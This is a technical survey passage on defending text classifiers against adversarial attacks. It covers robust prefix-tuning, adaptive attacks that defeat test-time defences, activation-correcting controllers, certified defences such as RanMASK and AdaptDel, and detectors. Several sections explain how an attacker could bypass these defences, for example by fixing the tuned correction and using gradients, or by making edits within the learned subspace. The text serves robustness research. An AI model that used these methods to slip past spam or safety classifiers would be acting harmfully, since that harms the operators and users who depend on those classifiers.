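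The texts in a batch share one extra prefix, so each text's correction depends on the others. Yang and Liu tested how much this sharing contributes to the defense against universal triggers by reducing the batch to a single text. Accuracy on SST-2 under these triggers was 73.09%, compared with 85.72% for larger batches. Sharing evidently helps, but about five sixths of the improvement over the undefended prefix remains without it.

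Yang and Liu also tested batches that mixed clean and attacked texts, as a deployed classifier would receive them, and the extra prefix still raised accuracy. On an even mixture of clean reviews and reviews attacked with PWWS, the undefended prefix would score about 55%, the average of its scores on the two kinds. Robust prefix-tuning would score about 71% if it did as well on the mixture as on each kind alone. Doing so is harder because the clean texts need no correction and the attacked ones may need different corrections from one another.

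Because the texts in a batch share one correction, the same text can receive different labels depending on what other people submitted at that moment. An attacker who sends many texts at once could also influence the correction applied to everyone else's texts. Classifying one text at a time avoids both problems but gives up the efficiency of batches.

### Changes in attention

Yang and Liu examined how the extra prefix changes the model's attention. In the misspelt version of "one from the heart", attention in the top layer became nearly equal across the tokens. THUMT Blog compares this to a bag-of-words model, which averages all the word vectors and ignores their order, so that no single altered token can dominate. When the trigger "lifts mates who" stood before "it's just filler", importance moved from the trigger to the word "filler". Both patterns were statistically significant over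 many texts, although the researchers caution that attention isn't a reliable explanation of a model's decisions. They also interpret the method as optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired path. The layers are successive moments, the activation is the system's position, and P′ is the steering that returns it to the path.

### Storage, time and upkeep

Each projection matrix has 1,024 × 1,024 numbers and takes 4 MB, so the three matrices take 12 MB per task, about six times the size of the 1.9 MB prefix they protect. For a hundred tasks, total storage rises from 915 MB to about 2.1 GB, which is far below the 72.5 GB needed for a hundred full copies of the model. Tasks can't simply share the matrices, because each prefix produces its own activations.

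Much of this storage is unnecessary. Q takes up 4 MB however few directions it keeps, but the operator could store the directions themselves. If the rows of a matrix V are the p leading directions, then Q = VᵀV and the loss becomes

‖h − (hVᵀ)V‖₂,

which gives exactly the same distance. Each direction takes 4 KB. With 100 directions per layer, the three layers would need about 1.2 MB, less than the prefix. If PCA keeps more than 512 of the 1,024 directions, the operator can store the discarded ones instead, since the distance from the subspace is just the length of the activation's component along them. The total therefore never needs to exceed 6 MB, half the original figure, and the classifier's predictions would be the same apart from rounding.

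The extra computation is harder to avoid. Robust prefix-tuning raised the time needed to classify the SST-2 test set from 0.3 to 1.0 GPU minutes, and the SNLI test set from 0.7 to 6.5. This adds roughly 23 milliseconds for each of the 1,821 SST-2 reviews and 35 for each of the nearly 10,000 SNLI pairs. The serving software also has to calculate gradients, which ordinary classification doesn't require.

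Adversarial training adds computation during training but none for each text processed afterward. On SST-2, it added 1,400 GPU minutes to 100 passes of prefix training. Robust prefix-tuning adds the same amount after processing about 3.6 million reviews. On SNLI, where adversarial training was very slow, the totals match only after about 25 million pairs. A task with little traffic may never process that many texts, but a busy spam filter could do so within days.

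Upkeep is easy by comparison. A new attack requires no new search or retraining, because the method doesn't use attacked texts. A new task requires one extra pass through its training texts to collect activations. At the speed of the ordinary test runs, that would take about a minute for SST-2 and 40 minutes for SNLI. Retraining a prefix or replacing the base model changes the activations, so the operator has to build new matrices.

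### Texts that fooled a different classifier

How much robustness the method adds depends on which classifier the attacker was trying to fool. Yang and Liu's attacked texts seem to have come from attacks on the undefended prefix. In THUMT Blog's examples, the same misspelt sentence and the same trigger go through the ordinary prefix and then the tuned one. There is no sign of a second search for attacks that fool the tuned classifier.

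Si and colleagues' control experiment shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Merely retraining an undefended BERT raised accuracy on saved PWWS texts from about 19% to 45%, and Yang and Liu's rise from 16.64% to 50.36% is not much larger. The two experiments don't establish how much of that gain is real, because the models and attack settings differ and adding a small prefix may change a classifier less than retraining it does. But they make it unsafe to treat 50.36% as the accuracy an attacker would face.

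The same caution applies to universal triggers. Accuracy is 85.72% with P′ in place, so "lifts mates who" and similar triggers stop working, but an attacker could look for new ones that still work. The gains under the two blind attacks, VIPER and SCPN, are better evidence because a second run would produce much the same texts. The small gain on AG's News under VIPER therefore deserves more weight than its size suggests.

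A new PWWS attack on the tuned classifier would be practical. Judging by Yang and Liu's augmentation times, attacking the 1,821 SST-2 test sentences takes about 20 GPU minutes with the ordinary prefix. If tuning made every query ten times slower, the attack would still finish in under four hours. With one text per batch, the method involves no deliberate randomness, so the attacker wouldn't need to repeat queries and average the answers.

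### An adaptive attack on a closely related defence

No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on robust prefix-tuning. However, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) broke closed-loop control, the image-classifier defense behind its optimal-control interpretation. Like robust prefix-tuning, closed-loop control uses PCA to find a subspace for each layer's activations, then runs several gradient steps on each input to bring the activations closer to that subspace. The main difference is that closed-loop control adds a correction directly to the activations, while Yang and Liu's method can change them only through a prefix.

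Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. The undefended classifier's accuracy under attack was 0%.

| Test of the defended classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 89.1 |
| Images from an attack on the undefended classifier | 34.5 |
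| The same attack, run on the defended classifier | 9.5 |
| A stronger attack on the defended classifier | 5.6 |

Croce and colleagues reject two arguments the original researchers gave for why an adaptive attack was infeasible. The first was that the attack would have to steer every correction towards zero, but a classifier can still be wrong after a large correction. The second was that gradients through the whole tuning process are hard to calculate, but the attacker doesn't need exact gradients. Croce and colleagues let the defence finish tuning, treated the resulting corrections as fixed, and calculated the gradient for the final pass alone. Attacks using this approximation removed most of the apparent robustness.

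An attacker with access to the weights could do the same to robust prefix-tuning. They would let the program tune P′, hold it fixed, calculate which words or characters most influence the answer, edit the text and repeat the process. An attacker using PWWS would need only the output scores. Text is more restrictive than images because an attacker can't change a word by 2/255, as they can a pixel value, and a correction through a shared prefix may fail differently from a direct one. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that robust prefix-tuning would collapse, but the evidence for its robustness is of the same kind as the 34.5% in the table.

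Croce and colleagues examined nine defences that optimise something at test time, including closed-loop control, and found all nine less robust than their inventors had reported. Four made an already robust classifier slightly worse. Another had a reported accuracy of 79.2% under attack, but an attack that used only the predicted labels reduced it to 66.6%, the same as the classifier's accuracy without the defence. The defences slowed classification by factors of 2 to 518, with a factor of 59 for closed-loop control. Croce and colleagues recommend testing any such defence with attacks transferred from the undefended model, attacks that only query the defended system, and attacks that use its gradients.

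### Correcting activations without gradient steps

Later work on closed-loop control removed the search at test time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models fine-tuned with LoRA. "PID" stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three parts of a standard industrial controller. In a language model, the proportional part responds to the current layer's activations, the integral part to the sum of the activations so far, and the derivative part to the change since the previous layer. Their experiments use the proportional and derivative parts.

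Like Yang and Liu, they collect activations from correctly classified training texts. They keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variation, and then use a formula for the correction instead of several rounds of gradient steps. To get the formula, they treat each layer as an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect an activation but never stretch it. Real layers aren't like this, but the assumption makes the effect of the correction easy to calculate. Let z be the disturbance that an attack causes at the input, and split it into a part z∥ within the subspace and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. After t layers, the squared error is

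(α₀² × α₁² × … × αₜ₋₁²)·‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖².

Each α is a number below 1 that depends on a setting c, which discourages large corrections. With three layers and c = 1, the values are 0.38, 0.40 and 0.50, and their product is 0.077. An error of length 2.24 at right angles to the subspace, as in the earlier example, would shrink to 0.17. The second term has no such factor, so an error within the subspace passes through all the layers at full size. The two-dimensional example had the same weakness, where the attack moved the activation along the line. An adaptive attacker would therefore look for edits whose effect lies mostly within the subspace.

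Chen and colleagues tested DistilBERT, BERT-large and two sizes of RoBERTa on SNLI and on MNLI, a more varied test of the same kind. The attacks were A2T, TextFooler, TextBugger and PSO, a word substitution attack that evolves a population of candidate texts. On average, the controller improved accuracy by nearly 10% for ordinarily trained models and about 5% for adversarially trained ones. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the average gain on SNLI was over 20%, but on MNLI its accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 2.5%.

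For a modular deployment, this design improves on robust prefix-tuning because it adds almost no computation per text and corrects each text independently of the rest of the batch. It may need more storage, since the controller acts throughout the network. One full 1,024 by 1,024 matrix for each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers would take 96 MB per task, though storing only the leading directions could again reduce this. The threat model specifies which edits an attacker may make, but not whether the attacker can query the controlled model. A fixed formula is easier to attack than a tuning process, because an attacker with the weights can compute exact gradients through it.

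A flat subspace may also be too crude a description of normal activations. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) uses a learned, curved region instead. According to *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), the method trains InfoGAN, a generative model, on the vector representations of texts and projects each input onto the learned region before classification. A curved region could fit the data more closely, but the operator would have to train and store a generative model as well as the task module.

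### Test-time tuning for images

Test-time tuning of small modules has since become an active line of research for vision-language models. These models, such as CLIP, classify an image by matching it to descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". Their prompts can be short sequences of trained vectors, much like prefixes. The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two defences that tune such prompts at test time. R-TPT tunes the prompt until the model makes confident predictions on several altered copies of the image, then combines the predictions from the most trustworthy copies. TAPT tunes prompts for both the image and the text. It also tries to bring the statistics of attacked images closer to those of clean ones, which is similar to Yang and Liu's aim.

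These methods suggest that a few tuning steps can be enough. With *TAME* (2026), a single step raised average accuracy under attack by 15.3 to 25.9 points, depending on the model and prompt type. Accuracy on some data sets rose further with two or four steps. The extra time was 0.105 to 0.172 seconds per image. If most of robust prefix-tuning's benefit also came from the first step, an operator could cut its 5 or 10 steps to one and recover much of the lost speed.

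*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) compares its test-time method, A-TPT, with defences that act during training. The figures are averages over eight image data sets.

| Method | When it acts | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAFT | Training | 54.9 | 27.5 |
| TeCoA | Training | 33.4 | 32.2 |
| APT with TeCoA | Training | 40.2 | 38.9 |
| FARE | Training | 42.2 | 40.3 |
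| A-TPT | Test time | 58.6 | 40.3 |

A-TPT and FARE perform equally well under attack, but A-TPT's clean accuracy is 16 points higher. Yang and Liu's results are attractive for a similar reason, because robust prefix-tuning left clean accuracy unchanged. Unlike a permanent change to the model, which affects every input, a temporary correction can stay small for inputs that already look normal.

Absolute figures from different papers are hard to compare. *SS-TPT* (2026), another test-time method that needs no labels, had the highest average accuracy under attack in one comparison of test-time methods, at 18.1%. That comparison used a version of CLIP that TeCoA had already made more robust, yet TeCoA alone reached 32.2% in the table above, so the two tests must have differed in difficulty.

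Accuracy under attack is also a weaker measure of robustness if the attacker computes gradients without accounting for the tuning. This problem has already appeared in prompt tuning of vision transformers, which are image models built much like language models. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar and colleagues found that existing defences suffered from gradient obfuscation when they trained only a prompt. The gradients no longer pointed towards damaging changes to the image, but adaptive attacks still found such changes. Their method uses adaptive attacks in adversarial training and reaches about 40% accuracy under attack by tuning about 1% of the parameters.

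## Certified defences: guarantees from bounds and from random voting

Closed-loop control failed under an adaptive attack, and any defence supported only by tests could fail the same way. A certified defence aims to rule this out with a proof that holds as long as the alterations stay within a stated limit, regardless of how the attacker searches or what they know about the defence.

### What a certificate covers

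A certificate is useful only against the changes it covers. Some certificates cover any combination of synonyms from a fixed table, while others cover any replacement of up to d words, whether by synonyms, typos or nonsense. The number of replaced words is the Hamming distance between the original and altered texts, and the largest d that a certificate covers is its radius. Hamming certificates don't cover universal triggers, because a trigger makes the text longer. Edit-distance certificates also cover inserted and deleted words, so a three-word trigger falls within a radius of 3.

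The proof shows only that the label won't change, so the label may still be wrong. In experiments, researchers certify unaltered test texts whose correct labels they know and report certified accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. In deployment, the incoming text may already contain an attack. A radius of 3 then means that if the attacker replaced no more than three words, the classifier would have given the original text the same label.

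### Checking every synonym at once

Robin Jia and colleagues and, separately, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues certified text classifiers in 2019 with interval bound propagation (IBP). For each word, IBP finds the lowest and highest value in each dimension across the embeddings of the word and its listed synonyms. It then computes lower and upper bounds on each activation, layer by layer. No combination of these synonyms can change the predicted label if the lower bound on that label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score.

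Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, a between 0.3 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. If the score for "positive" is 2a − 0.5b and the score for "negative" is b − a, the first must lie between 0.4 and 1.1 and the second between −0.4 and 0.1. The ranges don't overlap, so no combination of synonyms can change the label from positive to negative.

IBP's ranges grow much faster than the activations can actually move. Suppose a layer only rotates a vector of 1,024 numbers, using weights that are all 1/32 or −1/32. If each input can move by r, each output can move by up to 1,024 × r/32 = 32r. IBP then assumes all the outputs can reach their extremes together, so after three such layers it allows a movement of 32³r, or 32,768r. But the change to the input vector is at most 32r long, and rotations don't lengthen it, so no number can move by more than 32r after any number of these layers.

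Bounds this loose can't certify any predictions. The usual remedy is to train the network on its worst possible scores under IBP, which pushes the weights towards values that keep the ranges narrow. Even then, according to Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), IBP is hard to scale to models as large as BERT. In a modular deployment, the weights that widen the ranges belong to the frozen base model, and a task module can add corrections but can't change those weights. An operator could train a new base model for narrow ranges, but would then have to retrain every module that used the old one.

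### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's internals. The system makes many randomly altered copies of the incoming text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. The proof depends only on how the copies are made and how many votes each label receives, so it works for a model of any size.

SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu proposed in 2020, makes the copies by replacing words with random synonyms. Its certificate can cover a text in which the attacker has replaced every word, provided that every replacement is in the defender's synonym table. This is a large assumption because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, some attacks allow up to 50 synonyms per word, others generate replacements with BERT during the attack, and a misspelling such as "hart" wouldn't be in any table of synonyms for "heart".

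*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced RanMASK, which removed the need for a table. RanMASK replaces randomly chosen words with the mask symbol used in BERT's pretraining. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker changes "Season grades for every college football team this fall" by replacing "grades" with "scores" and misspelling "football" as "fo0tba1l". With a third of the words masked, many copies show only one of the altered words or neither. *RobustMask* (2025) later applied the same idea to ranking search results.

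### Deriving the masking certificate

Let x be a text of h words. Each masked copy of x leaves k words visible, and the attacker replaces d words of x. Let p(x) be the share of all possible masked copies for which the classifier outputs the predicted label.

Now apply the same mask to the original text x and the altered text x′. If the mask hides all d altered words, the two copies are identical and must get the same label. The votes can differ only when at least one altered word is visible, and the chance of that is

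Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Even if every one of these copies switches to another label, the vote share can fall by no more than Δ:

p(x′) ≥ p(x) − Δ.

If p(x) − Δ is above 0.5, the predicted label keeps its majority and the attack fails. This bound comes from Levine and Feizi's 2020 defence for images, which hides pixels.

A 20-word review with two words visible has C(20, 2) = 190 possible copies. If the attacker replaces one word, C(19, 2) = 171 of them don't show it, so Δ = 1 − 171/190 = 0.10. If the attacker replaces four, C(16, 2) = 120 copies show none of them, so Δ = 0.37. A label with a vote share of 0.9 then keeps at least 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53 of the votes, so the review is certified against four replaced words. Five replaced words could reduce the share to 0.45.

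Zeng and colleagues use a tighter bound. Copies that already had the wrong label can't cost the predicted label any votes, so the loss is at most βΔ, where β is the share of correct votes among the copies that show an altered word. They can't calculate β without knowing which words the attacker will choose, so they approximate it by the overall share p(x). The label is then safe if p(x)(1 − Δ) is above 0.5. For the same 20-word review, the two rules require these vote shares:

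| Replaced words | Δ | Share needed, simple bound | Share needed, RanMASK's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.52 | Impossible | Impossible |

Very short texts are hard to certify. With one word visible, Δ is d/h, so no vote can certify a text against the replacement of half its words. The review "One from the heart" has four words, and the TextBugger attack described earlier misspelt two of them, so masking can't certify the review against that attack, however good the classifier is.

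### A gap in the tighter bound

RanMASK's approximation can certify a text whose label an attacker can still flip. Suppose four words in the 20-word review carry most of its sentiment. Of the 190 possible copies, 70 show at least one of these words, and the classifier gets all 70 right. It also gets 82 of the other 120 right, for a total of 152, or 80%. RanMASK's rule gives 0.80 × 0.63 = 0.505, which is just enough to certify the text against changes to any four words. The attacker then replaces those four words so that the classifier gets all 70 copies wrong. That leaves 82 correct votes out of 190, or 43%, so the label flips.

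The rule failed because β was 1 for those four words, while the approximation set it to 0.80. Zeng and colleagues tested the approximation by choosing the altered words at random, 200 times per text, and found that β and p(x) were very close. But an attacker would target the words that help the classifier find the right label, and copies that show those words are more likely than average to be classified correctly.

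The simple bound avoids this problem, but its certified radius is modestly smaller. AG's News stories average 43 words, and a masking rate of 90% leaves four visible. For a story of that length, a vote share between 0.84 and 0.90 certifies five words under RanMASK's rule and four under the simple bound. *MaskPure* (2024), a defence that fills the masked words back in, uses the same approximation as RanMASK, so its certificates have the same gap.

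### How many copies to sample

The system usually can't classify every possible copy, so it samples some and calculates a lower limit for p(x) at a chosen confidence level, typically 95%. If 90 of 100 sampled copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.84, which certifies three words of the 20-word review under the simple bound. If 900 of 1,000 agree, the limit rises to about 0.88, which certifies four.

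Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to certify it. The share can feasibly be calculated exactly for short texts under heavy masking, although they say it can't. The 20-word review has only 190 possible copies, so classifying all of them would give the exact share with less work than sampling 1,000. Their example, a 20-word text with five words masked, has 15,504 possible copies. They give 1,860,480 because they count each set of five words once for every order in which the program could pick them.

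At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in twenty could be wrong because of an unlucky sample. An operator who certifies thousands of texts a day would want a higher confidence level, which requires either more copies or a smaller radius.

### RanMASK's certificates

Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on masked texts and certified 1,000 test texts from each data set. The median radius in the table is the largest number of replaced words for which the classifier correctly labels and certifies at least half the texts. These figures use the approximation for β.

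| Words masked | AG's News, clean (%) | AG's News, median radius | SST-2, clean (%) | SST-2, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | None |

The two tasks differ because a news story usually contains many words that reveal its topic, so a few surviving words are enough to classify it. The sentiment of a film review may rest on a single word such as "love". At a masking rate of 90%, that word is hidden in nine copies out of ten, and training on SST-2 failed altogether at that rate.

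### When voting only hides the scores

Attacks such as TextFooler alter texts much more freely than these certificates allow. Zeng and colleagues tested the finished system against such attacks, using 100 copies per query. Under TextFooler, RanMASK raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 15.8% to 55.1% on AG's News and from 3.9% to 21.5% on SNLI.

On SST-2, the first version improved the result only from 5.4% to 12.9%. A later version reached 23.4% by using a language model to mask improbable words more often, since those are more likely to be the attacker's. The certificate doesn't cover this later version, because the proof requires each mask to be equally likely for the original and the altered text, and here the attacker's words influence which masks the system uses.

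Some of the measured robustness comes from voting hiding information from the attacker. TextFooler uses changes in the score for the right label to guide its search. If all 100 copies vote for "sports" both before and after an edit, the score doesn't change, so the search gets no guidance. To measure this effect, Zeng and colleagues compared counting votes with averaging the classifier's scores over the copies, which reveals small changes. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler, which was 5.6% without a defence.

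| Defence | Votes counted (%) | Scores averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6 | 26.1 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 68.6 | 13.2 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 51.9 | 47.3 |

At a masking rate of 5%, RanMASK certifies almost nothing and loses most of its apparent robustness when the attacker can see the scores change. At 90%, it loses fewer than five points. An operator who chose the masking rate by testing against TextFooler with voting would pick 5% and get the weakest defence in the table. SAFER loses 52 points when the attacker can see the scores change, even though its synonym table was the one TextFooler used. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging scores when testing a defence, although they expect voting to help in deployment. Voting would hinder an attack less if the attack needed only the final label or changed several words at a time.

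The 47.3% for heavy masking is among the more convincing results for any defence so far, because the attack queried the defended system and used scores as a guide. The defence lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

### Deleting words instead of hiding them

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, extend certificates to inserted and deleted words. Their system makes each copy by deleting every word independently with probability ψ. Suppose that an attacker inserts j words into a text. With probability ψ^j, a copy loses all the inserted words, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of the original. The label therefore keeps a vote share of at least

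p(x′) ≥ ψ^j · p(x).

At a deletion rate of 90%, a three-word universal trigger leaves a label with at least 0.9³ = 0.729 of its original share of the votes. Any text whose label gets more than 69% of the votes is therefore safe from every three-word trigger, including those the attacker finds by searching against the defended system. Adversarial training and augmentation offered no such protection. But the proof only works if the deletion rate ψ is above 79%, since ψ³ must exceed 0.5. RanMASK's clean accuracy on SST-2 dropped to about 81% at a similar masking rate, so the guarantee may greatly reduce accuracy on short reviews.

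A single rate also suits some texts better than others. At 90%, a 20-word text keeps about two words and a 1,000-word text keeps about 100, which is probably more than the classifier needs. AdaptDel therefore raises the rate with the length |x|:

ψ(x) = max(ψ_min, 1 − k/|x|).

For IMDB's film reviews, ψ_min is 90% and k is 23, so a 1,000-word review loses 97.7% of its words and keeps about 23. At a fixed removal rate of 97.7%, a unanimous vote could withstand 29 inserted words, compared with six at 90%.

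The varying rate complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts words also changes the rate. Huang and colleagues handle this by considering the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes, which is right on exactly those copies whose probability drops most when the text changes. If the label stays the same with that classifier, it also stays the same with the real one. Unlike RanMASK's rule, this argument requires no guess about how the votes are spread. A variant, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to search for the best number of words to keep in each group.

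Huang and colleagues tested these methods with RoBERTa on Yelp star ratings, IMDB reviews, SpamAssassin emails, and the LUN collection of unreliable news. Each cell lists clean accuracy in percent, average radius in words, and seconds per text on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Data set | Undefended, clean (%) | RanMASK | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3 | 57.2 / 0.61 / 9.3 | 57.0 / 0.99 / 2.1 | 56.2 / 0.77 / 2.5 |
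| IMDB | 93.5 | 86.9 / 2.33 / 13.3 | 88.0 / 2.86 / 2.9 | 88.1 / 2.77 / 1.8 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0 | 97.7 / 5.09 / 13.9 | 97.7 / 6.25 / 4.1 | 96.9 / 12.35 / 1.9 |
| LUN | 99.2 | 97.9 / 4.83 / 14.6 | 97.9 / 5.65 / 3.2 | 95.1 / 10.69 / 2.2 |

RanMASK's radius counts only replaced words, so the same radius is a weaker guarantee for RanMASK than for AdaptDel. All the times are for 5,000 copies, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it. AdaptDel is faster because a deleted word takes no time to process, while a mask symbol takes as long as a word.

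Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts within the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly ten million, so this increase means the certificate covers only four or five more word edits.

The task matters more than the method. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95%, the average radius for SpamAssassin rose from 0.5 to 11.6 words, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. For Yelp, the radius rose from 0.2 to only 1.4 words, and clean accuracy fell from 68% to 48%. A reader can often recognise spam from a dozen surviving words but would struggle to tell a three-star review from a four-star one with so few.

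### Filling the gaps with a language model

Masked and shortened texts differ greatly from what a language model normally reads, so RanMASK and AdaptDel both train the classifier on them. Self-denoised smoothing (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this training by using a large language model to fill in the masked words, then classifying the completed text. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) object in *CluCERT* that nothing checks whether the new words make sense, and that generating so many copies is slow.

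CluCERT first uses a language model to pick out the most important words and discards the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text by replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and other lists. A smaller model turns each copy into a vector, a clustering program groups similar vectors, and only the copies in the largest group count in the vote. Wang and colleagues tested it with ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each data set, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They gave the other two methods the same shortened texts.

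| Average radius in words | SST-2 | AG's News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT processed 1,000 copies about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoised smoothing. In a separate test with Vicuna, an open model, TextBugger flipped the labels of 41.3% of correctly labelled SST-2 reviews with CluCERT, 44.6% with self-denoised smoothing and 52.3% with RanMASK.

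CluCERT's radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees. Wang and colleagues replace an unknown factor in their bound with the vote share, much as RanMASK does. Their proof also assumes that the original and altered texts produce identical copies whenever the mask hides all the altered words. This holds if the replacements depend only on the visible words, but looking up synonyms requires the hidden word itself. If an attacker has changed "thoughtful" to "polite", the program will look up synonyms of "polite", so the copies can differ.

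The first step is also a problem, because the radius counts changes to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original could change which words the language model keeps, so one edit by the attacker might become several. Finally, clustering selects which copies vote, and an altered text may produce a different largest group. The bound on how far the vote can shift is for a vote by all the copies, so it doesn't apply when only a selected group votes.

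Self-denoised smoothing doesn't have the synonym problem, because the language model fills each gap from the visible words alone.

### Voting with a task module

Voting fits the storage limits of a modular deployment well, because the base model stays fixed and each task still needs only one module of the usual size. All the copies of a text use that same module, so they are easy to process in one batch, whereas AdpMixup uses a separate mixture for every input. The module trains on random noise rather than attacks, so new attacks don't require retraining.

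The training itself doesn't take much compute. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary Yelp classifier in 30 passes, which took about 52 GPU hours. AdaptDel needed 155 passes but only about 43 GPU hours, because the shortened texts made each pass much faster. RanMASK took 104 GPU hours. AdaptDel+ needs a further 8 to 12 GPU hours of calibration per data set, or around 1,000 GPU hours for a hundred tasks.

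It is less clear whether a small module can learn the task from texts with nine words in ten missing. RanMASK and AdaptDel got their results by fine-tuning RoBERTa models on such texts, so we can infer little from them about what a prefix or a LoRA module could do with a frozen base. Han and colleagues trained adapters to fill in hidden words, but then used them to classify complete texts. Yang and Liu's prefix trained slowly even on complete reviews and may be too small to learn from fragments.

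RanMASK relies on a base model pretrained with the mask symbol, as BERT and RoBERTa were. GPT-2 was not, so a GPT-2 module would have to learn what the symbol means. Deletion avoids this problem because the shortened text contains only ordinary words.

Changing the masking rate can also require retraining. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) retrained the classifier when it lowered RanMASK's rate from 90% to 30%. AdaptDel+ avoids this by training at random deletion rates between 70% and 99%, so the operator can then choose a rate in that range without changing the weights. Self-denoised smoothing could leave existing modules unchanged, because the shared base model could fill in the masked words for every task. The base model would have to do this well, which GPT-2 medium probably can't.

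The main drawback of random voting is the computation it requires. Yang and Liu's prefix-tuned GPT-2 medium took about 10 milliseconds per SST-2 review. At that speed, a vote over 100 copies would take about one second, and 1,000 copies would take about ten. Robust prefix-tuning, which already seemed slow, took about 33 milliseconds per review.

Deletion reduces the computation, since 1,000 copies with 90% of their words deleted contain about as many words as 100 full texts. Even so, at AdaptDel+'s speed of 1.9 seconds per email, certifying a million emails a day would keep about 22 A100 GPUs running continuously. Choosing labels without computing certificates would take roughly a fifth of that and protect recipients equally well. Certificates are mainly useful for measuring how robust the classifier is, which an operator can do once on a test set.

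### Certified changes and real attacks

A common objection to these guarantees is that attackers try to preserve a text's meaning and may change any number of its words. Huang and colleagues concede that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

The certificates cover too much because they include edits that change the correct label. If a critic calls a film "brilliant and moving", changing two words to make it "dull and tedious" reverses the correct label, but a classifier certified for two word changes must still output "positive", which is now wrong. A large radius is therefore undesirable for short reviews, and RanMASK may lose some of its clean accuracy on SST-2 because it ignores words that matter. In a 230-word email, by contrast, changing five words rarely turns spam into legitimate mail.

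The certificates also cover too few word changes. VIPER's character swaps and SCPN's paraphrases can alter most of the words in a text, well beyond a radius of five. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* reports that MAYA, an attack that rewrites phrases and sentences as well as single words, reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG's News to 19.8%. This doesn't contradict the certificates, since MAYA changes more words than they cover, but it shows how little protection they guarantee against an attacker who rewrites freely.

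A larger certificate also doesn't reliably mean better results against practical attacks. Huang and colleagues attacked 200 IMDB reviews, allowing up to 3,000 queries and two hours per review. Under the TextFooler attack, AdaptDel kept 48.5% accuracy, while CERT-ED, an earlier method with a fixed deletion rate and smaller certificates, kept 53.0%. A model trained with FreeLB fell to 10.0%. Under CLARE, an attack that can also insert and delete words, FreeLB kept 73.5% accuracy and AdaptDel 66.5%, even though AdaptDel's certificates cover such edits. The time limit may also make the voting methods look more robust than they are, because attacks that ran out of time counted as failures and voting slows every query.

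The case for certificates is much stronger for emails. On SpamAssassin, TextFooler reduced AdaptDel's accuracy only from 96.0% to 94.0%, while FreeLB's fell from 97.0% to 51.0%.

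## Detecting attacked inputs and rewriting them

Random voting changes how a classifier makes every decision, and the operator usually has to train the classifier on damaged texts first. Detectors and rewriters are mostly separate from the classifier. A detector flags texts that an attacker has probably altered, and the operator can refuse them, relabel them or pass them to a person. A rewriter turns each text into a cleaner version before the classifier reads it.

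Yang and Liu objected that someone has to maintain a detector alongside the model. The work this involves varies greatly between designs.

| Method | What the operator stores | What a new task requires |
|---|---|---|
| RS&V and FGWS | Synonym lists and word counts | Counting words in the training texts |
| MLMD | A second language model, shared by all tasks | Choosing a threshold |
| TextShield | A small detector for each classifier | Attacking the new classifier, then training a detector |
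| RAPID | Extra outputs in each classifier | Attacking the new classifier, then retraining it |
| ATINTER, a rewriter | One model of 220 million parameters, shared by all tasks | Nothing, though retraining helps |

### Replacing random words and voting

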